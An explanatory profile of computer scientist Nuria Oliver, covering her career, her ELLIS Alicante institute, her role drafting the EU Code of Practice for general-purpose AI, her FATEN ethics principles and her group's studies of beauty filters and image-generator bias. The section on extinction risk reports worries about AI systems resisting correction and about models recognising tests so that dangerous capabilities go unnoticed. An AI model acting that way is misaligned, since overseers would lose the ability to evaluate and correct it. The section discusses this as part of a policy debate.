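# Nuria Oliver on human-centric AI and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

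## Who Nuria Oliver is and the positions she has held

Nuria Oliver is a Spanish computer scientist who builds statistical models of human behaviour and studies how people and intelligent machines affect each other. She directs ELLIS Alicante, a small research foundation in Spain, and argues for human-centric AI, which is designed and governed to serve people and protect their rights. Article 1 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, also lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes. In 2024 and 2025, Oliver helped put part of that law into practice by co-chairing the group that wrote the transparency and copyright rules in the EU's first Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots.

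Nuria Oliver is an engineer. Before she ran a research institute or advised governments, she spent nearly two decades at large technology and telephone companies, studying what computers can infer about people from their behavioral data.

### Modelling behaviour, from MIT to Valencia

Oliver studied telecommunications engineering in Madrid and worked briefly as a software engineer at Telefónica, the Spanish telephone company. She moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1995, according to Academia Europaea's *Nuria Oliver*. She joined the Human Dynamics group of the MIT Media Lab and completed her doctorate there in 2000 under Alex "Sandy" Pentland, as MIT Media Lab's *Nuria Oliver* confirms. Data-Pop Alliance's *Nuria Oliver* describes her doctoral subject as "perceptual intelligence", which concerns computers that sense the people around them and interpret what those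 people are doing. In her thesis, she fitted probabilistic models to examples of people acting alone and with each other, instead of writing rules for what a given behaviour looks like.

Oliver next worked at Microsoft Research, from 2000 to 2007. In 2001, she and her colleague Eric Horvitz gave a live demonstration of software that recognised what was happening in an office from sound, video and the user's activity at the computer. The version the team published soon afterwards worked in layers. A lower layer turned short stretches of signal into simple labels, such as speech or one person in view. An upper layer used the sequence of those labels to estimate the most probable activity, such as a phone call or a conversation with a visitor.

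Such a system is useful because it can tell when its user is on the phone and avoid interrupting. But the same kind of inference works just as well on things a person has not chosen to disclose. Oliver built her career on this technique, and much of what her institute now studies, including privacy and covert influence on behaviour, concerns its risks.

At the end of 2007 Telefónica rehired her as a scientific director to set up a research team in Barcelona. She stayed until 2016, and in those years her main sensor changed from the office microphone to the mobile phone. She then became chief data scientist of Data-Pop Alliance, a non-profit that applies large data sets to development and humanitarian problems, and whose academic director is her former supervisor, Pentland. From 2017 to 2019 she was also Vodafone's first global director of data science research, according to *Nuria Oliver*,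 a biography from CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that she advises on AI. She was chief scientific adviser to the Vodafone Institute, the company's think tank, until 2024. She has also sat on the board of Bankia, a Spanish bank.

Oliver worked for Telefónica and Vodafone, which hold records of where millions of customers go and whom they call. Both companies had reason to welcome research that found public benefits in such records. That doesn't make the research wrong, but it means she isn't a disinterested advocate of "data for social good". Her years in industry also gave her direct knowledge of what companies can infer from data, which many critics of the technology lack.

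From March 2020 to April 2022 (dates from LESI 2024, a conference biography), Oliver was commissioner to the president of the Valencian region for AI strategy and for data science against COVID-19. She led a team of more than twenty researchers who modelled mobility and infections and ran a large public survey. The team advised the regional government by supplying estimates, and the government chose the measures. Drawing on this work, Oliver (2022) argued in *Data Science for Social Good* that governments need data science to base policies on evidence instead of intuition or political interest, and then to measure whether the policies worked. She wants public bodies to use more AI, under certain conditions.

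### ELLIS and the Alicante unit

Oliver is a co-founder of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of research groups founded in 2018. At the time, most of the leading AI laboratories and much of the investment were in North America and China, and the founders feared that Europe would train researchers only to lose them. They set out to link the good groups Europe already had and to make the network attractive to young scientists. Each student in the ELLIS doctoral programme has supervisors at two institutions and spends at least six months at the second. By the end of 2025, the network had 2 institutes, 41 units and one associate unit in 17 countries, according to ELLIS Alicante's *2025 Annual Report*.

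Oliver launched Alicante's bid for an ELLIS unit in 2019, and the unit began in 2020 as its own foundation. ELLIS units usually sit inside an established university or institute, but Alicante's had no such host. In a press release, ELLIS Alicante (2022) described it as the only unit in the network "created from scratch". It remains small, with eleven doctoral students and four postdoctoral researchers in 2025, the year its first four students completed their theses.

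The foundation sorts its research under three headings:

- **AI that understands us** covers models of human behaviour, in individuals and in large groups. This is the direct continuation of Oliver's own early work.
- **AI that interacts with us** covers chatbots and other assistants. One project is building a tutor that asks students questions in the manner of Socrates instead of handing them answers.
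- **AI that we trust** covers discrimination, loss of privacy, opacity, misinformation and the subliminal manipulation of behaviour.

Nine of the twelve projects in the 2025 report fall under the heading of trust. So the institute spends most of its effort on what goes wrong with AI, and its publications will probably emphasize this too.

The unit is funded mainly from public sources and receives less than the amount pledged in its founding documents. The Generalitat Valenciana, the regional government, pledged €1.5 million a year. Its 2025 budget contained €370,000 for running costs and €10,000 for research, together about a quarter of the pledge. The ministry signed the grant only on 11 November. The region first included its pledge in a formal grants plan in June 2020, when Oliver was already its AI commissioner. She therefore advised the government that paid for her institute, though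 this is not evidence that she took part in the funding decision.

ELLIS Alicante also receives funds from European projects. One of them, ELLIOT, began in July 2025, the month the Code of Practice was published, and has a budget of €28 million for 34 organisations. ELLIOT aims to develop open general-purpose models, and ELLIS Alicante contributes research on their ethics, biases and safety. Oliver's institute therefore has a modest stake in building the kind of model whose documentation she helped to regulate. The institute also takes part in an Intel research centre on responsible human–AI systems, and it gained six new institutional or corporate donors in 2025. Its top sponsorship level, at €500,000 in the first year, offers "influence in shaping research directions" and the option of a seat on the board. The foundation's scientific advisory board supports the research agenda and is not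 an outside check on it. Its members include Pentland and Bruno Lepri, who co-writes papers with Oliver.

Oliver still holds her main posts. ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (November 2025) lists her as vice-president of the network's board and director of the Alicante foundation, and the publication list in ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver* runs to June 2026. Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV* (2025) lists her as still at Data-Pop Alliance and lists the Vodafone Institute as a former employer.

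### Advisory and supervisory posts in Spain

Oliver has been a member and spokesperson of a high-level committee that advises the Spanish government on AI and big data. ESMARTCITY (2023), a Spanish trade publication, reported that Spain's National AI Strategy, the government's general plan for the field, has the stated aim of AI that is inclusive, sustainable and centred on citizens. The strategy carries no penalties, but the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which was set up under the strategy, can impose them.

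AESIA's August 2023 statute, in the official gazette BOE (2023), gives the agency the tasks of inspecting AI systems and, where European law allows, punishing breaches. A governing board oversees the agency. It appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal, drafts the budget, approves the accounts and can set up groups of independent experts. The government's AI Advisory Council and a standing committee on digitalisation jointly propose an AI expert from outside the ministries for one of the seats. They chose Oliver in December 2023, according to ESMARTCITY (2023), and the 2025 CV describes her as the board's only independent member.

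Under the statute, the president, who is the secretary of state for digitalisation, and four representatives of the digital ministry hold five of the board's nine votes, so the ministry can carry any motion without Oliver, who is an independent member. The president also breaks ties. The board only has to meet once every six months, and its members must keep its business confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn what Oliver argued for. The published record gives only results. For example, BOE (2026) announced that the members present had voted unanimously in December 2025 to appoint Alberto Gago Fernández as director from 7 January 2026, but did not list who attended.

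The seat gives her a voice in how Spain supervises AI systems, but not in the supervision of general-purpose models, which the AI Act reserves for the European Commission and its AI Office, set up by the Commission in January 2024. She also represents Spain on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, but that role gives her no say in supervising those models either, since the report reviews the evidence on risks and makes no rules.

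Unlike many academic critics of AI, Oliver uses terms that European public bodies have already adopted. When AESIA opened its offices in A Coruña, ESMARTCITY (2025) reported that the agency's task includes promoting AI that is trustworthy, ethical and centred on people. But the shared terms matter less than what they require companies to do differently. For general-purpose models, those requirements begin with Article 53 of the AI Act.

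### What the AI Act asks, and what a code of practice does

Most of the AI Act regulates AI by its use, with stricter duties for systems that can do more harm to people's safety or rights. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for models that can serve almost any use. Legislators were still working on the Act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose AI models.

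The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. A large language model is the typical example. The Commission's guidelines add a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model is a component of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. A company that builds its system around somebody else's model is a downstream provider.

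Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to do four things:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect authors who have reserved their rights against data mining;
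- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and other key details public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act uses this term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, whose providers must also assess and reduce those risks.

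The law does not specify, for example, how detailed the documentation of a training run must be or what a downstream provider needs to know in practice. A code of practice, a voluntary document drawn up at EU level under the AI Office's guidance, turns the law's general duties into concrete steps. Codes were a late addition to the law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to untested rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct and standard model descriptions. The final Act kept binding duties but offered codes as a way to meet them.

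A company that signs and follows a code approved by the Commission can cite this as evidence that it complies with the Act, but the evidence is not conclusive. A harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, has more legal force. A company that meets a published standard is legally presumed to comply with the law, while a code carries no such presumption. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed when the first Code appeared in July 2025. Because the AI Office still judges each case against the Act itself, signing the code would not protect a company that completed all its documentation but described its training data wrongly.

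Signing still has advantages. The Commission has announced that it will place more trust in signatories and focus on whether they keep their commitments, which it may also take into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, though it remains unclear how this would affect companies that have not signed. If a code fails or proves inadequate, the Commission may write common rules itself, which gives companies a reason to help draft a code they can accept.

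## Her arguments for human-centric AI and her views on AI risk

Oliver published her own requirements for AI before she helped write rules for it. She sums them up in the acronym FATEN, which she describes as an extension of the four basic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm). In July 2023 she explained each letter in *Ethical, responsible artificial intelligence for the common good*, an essay for Barcelona City Council's magazine. She gave slightly different versions in *AI will not be the solution* (2024), an interview that the council republished, and in *Inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales*, a magazine essay from November 2025.

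- F stands for fairness. A system must not discriminate, whether because of biased training data, a badly chosen model or a biased reading of the results.
- A stands for autonomy, accountability and augmentation. People must stay free to choose their own thoughts and actions, it must be clear who answers for a decision, and the system should support human judgment instead of replacing it.
- T stands for trust and transparency. Trust requires competence, competence that lasts, and honesty. A system is transparent when non-experts can easily observe and understand it. People should also know what data it collects about them, and whether they are talking to a machine.
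- E stands for "bEneficence" and equity, and since 2024 also for education. AI should do as much good as possible, with truthful content and a tolerable environmental cost. Equity concerns power, because a few American and Chinese companies hold much of the valuable data on human behaviour.
- N stands for non-maleficence. Developers should be prudent, protect privacy, make systems secure and reliable, and evaluate them thoroughly before release.

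Some of these requirements apply to a system and others to a whole society. A company can test its model for discrimination, but it can't fix compulsory schooling. Oliver wants new models of data ownership, but in 2025 she conceded that "ownership" is hard to define for something that people can copy endlessly at almost no cost.

She speaks about autonomy partly from experience. In the 2024 interview she said that "we can build – and I have built –" models of people's desires and personality that can influence their decisions subliminally, and that elections in the US and the UK had made this evident. The documented facts are narrower than her claim. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, used the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. This was a serious misuse of data, but it doesn't establish how many votes changed.

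### Applying FATEN to a loan

Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. To make the ranking fair, the bank might delete race from the data. Lepri, Oliver and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Algorithmic Decision-making Processes* that this often fails because a postcode can reveal much the same information. The bank might instead approve the same share of applicants from every group. But if the groups repay at different rates, its predictions become less accurate, and a creditworthy person in one group may still have a worse chance of getting a loan than a similar person in another.

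An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. The algorithm gives each applicant either a high score, meaning a 90% chance of repaying, or a low score, meaning a 40% chance. The scores are correct for both groups, and the bank lends only to people with high scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| High scores | 80 | 20 |
| Low scores | 20 | 80 |
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
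| Of these, applicants who get a loan | 72 (90%) | 18 (36%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, so in that sense the algorithm is fair. Yet a reliable applicant in group B is far less likely to get a loan. To give reliable applicants in group B the same 90% chance, the bank would have to lend to about 68 of the group's low scorers, and roughly 40 of those would default. Fairness would then conflict with non-maleficence (N), because some borrowers would end up with debts they can't pay.

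This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the example. Lepri and colleagues report a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others that no method can meet three conditions at once unless the groups repay at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are that scores are accurate within each group, that people who would repay get the same average score in every group, and that people who would default do too. In the example, the average score of those who would repay is 0.85 in group A and 0.58 in group B, so the second condition is not met. In the 2018 paper, they accept that people must therefore decide which kind of fairness matters for each problem, and that the answer will depend on their political philosophy. Oliver leaves this choice out when she calls for "guarantees" of non-discrimination in her later texts.

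Transparency creates another conflict. If the bank publishes its formula, applicants can change whatever the algorithm measures, such as their phone use, without becoming more likely to repay, which makes the scores less reliable. But if the bank keeps the formula secret, a rejected applicant can't challenge it. The 2018 paper describes a partial solution, in which the bank lodges a sealed copy of its formula in advance. It then uses a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the formula it used has a required property, without revealing the formula. This helps with accountability, but the applicant still doesn't understand the decision, so the bank falls short of transparency as Oliver defines it.

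None of her three versions of FATEN ranks the principles. The list is useful for checking that a bank has considered each kind of harm, but the bank or its regulator still has to decide which harm to accept more of.

### The papers with Lepri and Pentland

Bruno Lepri, a researcher at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento, led the 2018 paper and a longer review, *Ethical Machines* (Lepri, Oliver and Pentland, 2021). Both begin with the case for using algorithms to make decisions. Human decision-makers can be prejudiced, tired or corrupt, and their reasons are hard to inspect. An algorithm needs precise instructions, which could make discrimination easier to detect.

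The 2018 paper concentrates on discrimination and opacity. For example, it describes credit card companies cutting a customer's credit limit because other people who shopped at the same places had poor repayment histories. The 2021 review adds privacy. In a phone dataset of 1.5 million people with names removed, four points in place and time were enough to identify 95% of them. The review also warns against expecting too much from prediction. When 160 teams tried to predict outcomes in families' lives, such as eviction, the best models did only slightly better than simple baselines. So for some decisions, an algorithm may not be worth its risks even if it is fair.

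Many of the proposed remedies are technical. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person, often by adding random noise. For any two datasets that differ in one person's record, the probability of a given result may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In federated learning, organisations train a shared model without exchanging their raw data. According to the review, this doesn't fully guarantee privacy, because the model may memorise some of the data. For opaque models, the review covers both simpler designs, which people can follow but which tend to be less accurate, and explanations added afterwards. One type of explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the decision, so a bank could tell a rejected applicant how much less debt would have secured the loan.

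Other remedies are institutional. The authors draw on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who attributes opacity to companies' secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge and the complexity of the models. Only complexity has a mainly technical remedy. The authors suggest legislation to counter secrecy, though they expect powerful commercial and government interests to resist it. To address the lack of knowledge, they suggest education and independent experts who advise the people affected. The 2021 review also discusses data cooperatives, which are owned and controlled by their members and legally required to manage members' data for the members' benefit.

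OPAL, short for Open Algorithms, combines both kinds of remedy. Phone companies keep their records on their own servers, and outsiders send in algorithms that experts and public institutions have approved. In 2018 pilots were under way in Senegal and Colombia. Several of the authors worked for Data-Pop Alliance or the MIT Media Lab, which helped lead the project, so they were partly describing their own work. They acknowledged that OPAL does nothing about how a company uses data internally and can't remove bias from the data itself. Those gaps are a good reason to want regulation as well, since voluntary tools only affect companies that choose to use them.

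The 2021 review defines human-centric AI as a social and technological framework that "enhances the abilities of individuals" and serves human development. It specifies that the aim isn't to make AI more trustworthy so that more people adopt it, whereas the AI Act counts wider uptake among its purposes. Oliver and the EU use the same phrase, but a lawmaker could meet the EU's goal with wider use of safe products, while the review's criterion is whether those products leave people more capable.

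### Generative AI and regulation

Oliver repeatedly raises this concern for human ability in her writing on generative AI. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, she published *The future is not written, will an algorithm write it?* in the newspaper ABC. She argued that people are lazy by nature and lose abilities they don't use, so society could plausibly stop writing. In November 2025 she extended the warning to critical thinking, empathy and reading comprehension. Neither article presents a study of people who lost these skills, so her warning is a testable hypothesis.

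She also argued in 2025 that generative AI can be original but isn't creative, because it lacks the convictions that can lead a painter to break with every influence. Her argument is about how and why people make art, so better machine-made pictures would not refute it.

She is less convincing when she claims in the same essay that AI is "undoubtedly" not more intelligent than humans. She wrote that today's systems may beat the best human at a task such as chess or translation, but can do only that task. This is true of a chess program but not of a large language model, and the Code she had helped to write four months earlier deals with models that perform many different tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose systems that write code, answer expert-level science questions and have reached gold-medal standard on International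 Mathematical Olympiad questions.

Oliver has consistently argued for regulating AI. In July 2023 she called for external bodies to check that companies comply with ethical principles, or for laws that require open processes and code. In November 2025 she asked for "solid" regulation, independent audits and digital rights built in from the start. She argues for education as well as law. In a May 2023 interview, summarised in ELLIS Alicante's *We accept addictive technology and we give it to our children* (2023), she proposed teaching computational thinking in primary schools, without computers.

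Her booklet *Inteligencia artificial, naturalmente*, which Spain's economy ministry published in 2020, is part of the same effort to educate the public. She mentioned it in Nayar Systems' *Interview with Nuria Oliver* (2022) after correcting two common misconceptions, that AI is about robots and that it belongs to the future. She pointed out that people already used AI whenever they searched the internet or got a film recommendation.

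### Extinction risk and present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to El Cronista, the signatories wrote that laboratories were racing to build digital minds that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control.

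Oliver replied in El País on 3 May 2023 with *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*. She agreed that AI urgently needed governance but thought the proposed pause was impractical. She argued that OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4 for anyone to tell which systems were "more powerful", and that six months was far too short, since the EU had already spent over two years on the AI Act.

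She objected mainly to the letter's priorities. She traced them to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral aims, and argued that it can justify ignoring poverty and inequality as long as they don't threaten humanity's survival. She wrote that in AI, longtermism draws attention away from existing harms, including discrimination, loss of privacy, low pay for data workers, carbon emissions, false content and the concentration of power in a few companies.

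Some people may have supported the letter because of longtermism, but their motives don't determine whether the danger is real. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to fear a system that nobody can switch off. Worry about extinction may also have taken money or attention from other harms, but Oliver gave no evidence that it had.

People who put loss of control first have a good reply to her. A bank that discriminates can find the error in its records and correct it, but if a capable system resisted correction, there might be no second chance, so regulators could not wait to measure the harm before acting. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who signed the letter, warned of trouble once machines have self-preservation as a goal, according to Boyle's AFP story *¿La inteligencia artificial podría acabar con la humanidad?* The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who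 thought the letter too weak, argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) that a laboratory could cross a critical threshold without noticing. Bengio and colleagues have since reported some evidence for that concern, finding that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. They also acknowledge that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work.

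Oliver has only partly addressed this reply. Asked in November 2022 whether human intelligence would become subservient to AI, she answered that AI already had an immense impact while still inferior or close to human intelligence. In 2025 she wrote that comparing the two makes no sense. But a system needn't surpass people at everything to be hard to control, and the limits of today's systems don't determine what later ones will do. Her principle of non-maleficence comes closer to an answer, since it includes prudence and thorough safety checks before release, and both would apply to loss of control as much as to bias. So she and Bengio disagree more about which risks to prioritize than about whether developers should test their systems.

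Her priorities changed little between May 2023 and November 2025, when she again listed discrimination, privacy, manipulation and the carbon footprint among AI's main problems. Oliver's article on the pause predates two other appeals. In late May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, according to Graphic News' *Especialistas de inteligência artificial adverte do risco de extinção* (2023). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support, The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. In her July 2023 essay she dismissed "apocalyptic sensationalism", but she had used almost the same phrase in the May article, before the extinction statement came out.

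### Her role in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UK government's membership list for it, updated in July 2025, gives Oliver as Spain's nominee to the expert panel. More than thirty governments and international bodies each nominate one panel member, so her work on the report doesn't show that she changed her mind. Both full editions, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include her in their author lists.

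Panel members advise the chair on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. For the 2026 edition they gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the text. One of those writers was Rishi Bommasani, who wrote the Code's Transparency Chapter with Oliver. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups. Readers therefore can't treat any passage in it as Oliver's opinion.

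The 2026 edition also covers less of what concerns her most. It is limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition included. It still covers manipulation and threats to human autonomy, both of which fall under her letter A.

### Women in computing

Oliver extends her argument about who holds power over AI to the people who build it. In November 2022 she put women at 10–15% of the world's AI experts, and in February 2024 at less than 20%. She gave no source for either estimate, and together they don't show that the share rose. She argues that a group of similar people is building systems that everyone uses, and that mixed teams produce more innovative solutions that suit more people. She also says the gender imbalance costs the EU economy billions of euros a year. Her remedies include mentoring, diversity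 requirements in hiring and promotion, more women in leadership, and workshops that reach girls early.

There is little doubt about the gender imbalance, but Oliver's evidence that it changes what companies build is thin. In the July 2023 essay, she supports the point about mixed teams with a 2020 Forbes article on diversity, innovation and financial results. A company's good results don't show that its algorithms treat women better. The essay also cites a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, but that bias came from the data, since the tool was trained on past applications, most of them from men. Her argument needs evidence that teams with more women notice such problems earlier or choose to build different products.

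## What her experiments and field studies found

Oliver has studied some of the dangers she warns about, especially discrimination and covert influence, in experiments, audits of software and studies of phone use. Most of this work measures perception, such as how people or programs judge a face, or behaviour, such as how someone uses a phone. A survey she ran during the COVID-19 pandemic comes closest to measuring wellbeing, since people reported on their health, work and finances. But none of the studies below followed people long enough to show whether a technology made their lives better or worse.

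### The beauty filter experiment

People tend to assume that an attractive person is also more intelligent, trustworthy or sociable, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. The effect is hard to study by comparing attractive people with unattractive ones, because they differ in other ways too. Beauty filters, which alter a face to make it more attractive, let researchers show the same person with and without the filter.

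In *What is beautiful is still good* (2024), Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, with Oliver as senior researcher, applied a popular filter to photographs of 462 people of different ages and ethnicities. They asked 2,748 participants to rate ten faces each on scales from 1 to 7. Five of the ten were filtered, but the researchers didn't mention the filter, and no participant saw the same person twice.

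The average attractiveness rating rose from 3.57 to 5.01 when faces were filtered. The median rating rose for 444 of the 462 people and fell for none, and the least attractive faces gained the most. The same people also got higher ratings for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness with the filter, as the halo effect predicts.

Within the filtered set, however, attractiveness said less about how people rated the other traits:

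| Trait | Extra rating per point of attractiveness, original faces | Same, filtered faces | Variation explained by attractiveness, original faces | Same, filtered faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 33% | 4% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18% | 7% |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 36% | 32% |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 26% | 19% |

If one original face was two points more attractive than another, participants typically rated it 0.6 points more intelligent. For two filtered faces with the same difference in attractiveness, the gap in rated intelligence was only 0.24 points.

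Gulati and colleagues explain this by saturation, meaning that once a face is attractive enough, further attractiveness adds little to how intelligent it seems. Only about 17% of the original faces scored 5 or more for attractiveness, compared with about 75% of the filtered ones. The filter also made faces more alike in attractiveness, which weakens any correlation, but this can't account for most of the drop. If each extra point of attractiveness had still gone with 0.30 more points of perceived intelligence, the narrower spread would have cut the variation explained from 33% to roughly 26%, rather than to 4%.

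Gender stereotypes became stronger. Participants rated women as more attractive but less intelligent than men, and both gaps were wider among the filtered faces. The paper also concludes that men found filtered women less intelligent than unfiltered women. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a model that rescaled the ratings of original and filtered faces separately, and the paper cautions against comparing the two scales.

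In *Lookism* (2024), Gulati, Lepri and Oliver suggest that filters could reduce discrimination based on looks by letting everyone meet the same standard of beauty. That would require nearly everyone to use them. In the experiment, which mixed filtered and unfiltered faces, the filtered ones were rated higher on every trait, so if only some job applicants filtered their photos, the others would be at a disadvantage. Even if everyone used a filter, the halo effect for sociability would hardly change, and women would fall further behind men in perceived intelligence. The experiment therefore gives more support to the worry that filters worsen discrimination than to the hope that they reduce it, at least while filter use is uneven.

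About 83% of the participants were white and 94% lived in the UK, the US or Canada. They gave their first impressions of still photographs, and those impressions may matter less once people meet. The happiness ratings measure how happy a stranger looked, so they aren't evidence about the wellbeing of people who use filters.

### Audits of Instagram and TikTok filters

Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, tested whether beauty filters apply a white standard of beauty, making people of all races look whiter. They took 5,000 faces from each of the seven racial groups in FairFace, a public set of labelled photographs, along with copies altered by eight popular Instagram filters. They ran both versions through two programs that estimate a person's race. If the filters make faces look whiter, the programs should give the filtered versions a higher score for "white".

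With both programs, the average "white" score out of 100 rose for all seven groups. With the first program, DeepFace, it rose from 4.4 to 7.2 for Black faces, from 10.1 to 15.1 for Indian faces and from 27.7 to 35.4 for Middle Eastern faces. The increases were often smaller with the second program, which was released with the FairFace photographs. Its score for Southeast Asian faces, for example, rose only from 27.0 to 27.7.

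The test shows how two classifiers respond to filtered photographs, but no human judged the faces, so it doesn't show that people see them as whiter. The second classifier also mislabelled many unfiltered faces as white, and it became better at recognising Latino faces after filtering, which is odd if the filters simply make everyone look white. Riccio and Oliver acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the shift comes from the filters and how much from the classifiers, or which altered features cause it. Applying an edit unrelated to beauty, such as blurring, would help show whether the "white" score rises anyway. The photographs were only about 300 pixels, and Riccio and Oliver expect larger effects at higher resolution.

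In *Filters of Identity*, a later audit of TikTok's Bold Glamour filter, Doh, Canali and Oliver (2025) report that it lightens skin, narrows noses and enlarges eyes and lips. They describe this as a Western standard of beauty, though fuller lips are not a particularly European feature. The filter classifies the user as a man or a woman, then applies different changes to each. It misclassifies people from some racial groups more often, especially Black women, and users can't correct the error.

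The paper proposes letting users set the strength of each change, switch off the gender guess and choose between several models of beauty. It also presents a design for a "Disclaimer Block", which shows what a filter has changed and by how much. These proposals match the autonomy and transparency in Oliver's FATEN principles, but the paper reports no test of whether seeing the display changes how people use filters or makes them feel better about their looks.

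### Whether AI models favour attractive faces

AI models learn from pictures and judgments that people have made, so they could pick up the halo effect too. In *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues gave the 924 photographs from the filter experiment to seven open models that handle both images and text. For each face, the model had to choose between two answers, such as "confident" or "insecure". The team used 91 such pairs and varied the order of the options, which took about seven million prompts.

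The filter made a statistically significant difference to the answers in 83.8% of the pairs, averaged over the seven models. (The paper's abstract gives 86.2%.) For the 33 pairs that set a good trait against a bad one, the share was 92.6%, and the filtered face almost always got the good trait more often. These percentages count the pairs with a detectable shift, which can be small. They don't measure the share of answers that attractiveness decided.

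The models also had to choose an answer, whereas a recruiter's software might decline to guess a stranger's honesty from a photograph. The team left out GPT-4, partly because the licences for the photographs prohibited its use and partly because its safeguards often stopped it from answering. All seven models were small and were released by early 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of AI.

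Image generators raise a related problem, because they decide what an "intelligent woman" looks like. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, created 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Their prompts varied race, gender and one trait, such as "trustworthy" or "unhappy". They converted each face into a list of numbers that represents its appearance, and calculated a score for each trait:

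L = (average distance to "unattractive" faces) − (average distance to "attractive" faces)

A positive L means faces with the trait look more like the model's "attractive" faces. Good traits had a positive L and bad traits a negative one across racial groups and both genders, though one result was too weak to count. In the newer version, even women generated with no trait in the prompt were closer to "attractive", but on one of the two measures men were not.

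The team then tested three programs that classify gender. On faces from the older generator, one program, InsightFace, recognised 84.8% of "happy" women as women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched the prompt, so if the generator drew an "unhappy woman" with masculine features and the program classified the face as male, that would count as the classifier's error. This probably explains only part of the gap, since FairFace, another of the three, recognised at least 91% of the women in every category from that generator.

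Oliver's group found a wider pattern in eight image models, four Western and four Chinese. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces from prompts with and without a named emotion. In six models, people aged 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces. Young Black women made up 1.3% on average, a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce. Prompts for negative emotions produced more men and faces that software rated as less attractive. It rated 46% of "disgusted" faces as low in attractiveness, compared with 3.4% of neutral ones. The expressions themselves may have lowered these ratings, so the attractiveness result is weaker evidence of bias than the change in gender.

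The strongest evidence on current systems comes from outside Oliver's group. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, using prompts that never mentioned looks. Human raters found the faces from all 23 generators with enough images more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points out of 7. Rating software, however, scored faces from three recent commercial systems as no more attractive than real photographs. The software's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, so audits that rely on such software, as Wei and colleagues' did for attractiveness, need human checks.

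Alvero and colleagues also ran a simulated hiring exercise with 570 Americans. Participants who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable, and advanced fewer of them to an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. This is somewhat reassuring about beauty filters, which also start from a real face, although filters can change a face more than ordinary retouching does.

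The bias may come partly from the reward models that developers use to score generated images and to train generators towards higher scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that these models give higher scores to more attractive versions of a face, whatever the caption. The Code of Practice's documentation form has an item on bias in training data, but a developer who checked only the original photographs would miss bias that the reward model introduces later.

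### Chatbots for students and people in crisis

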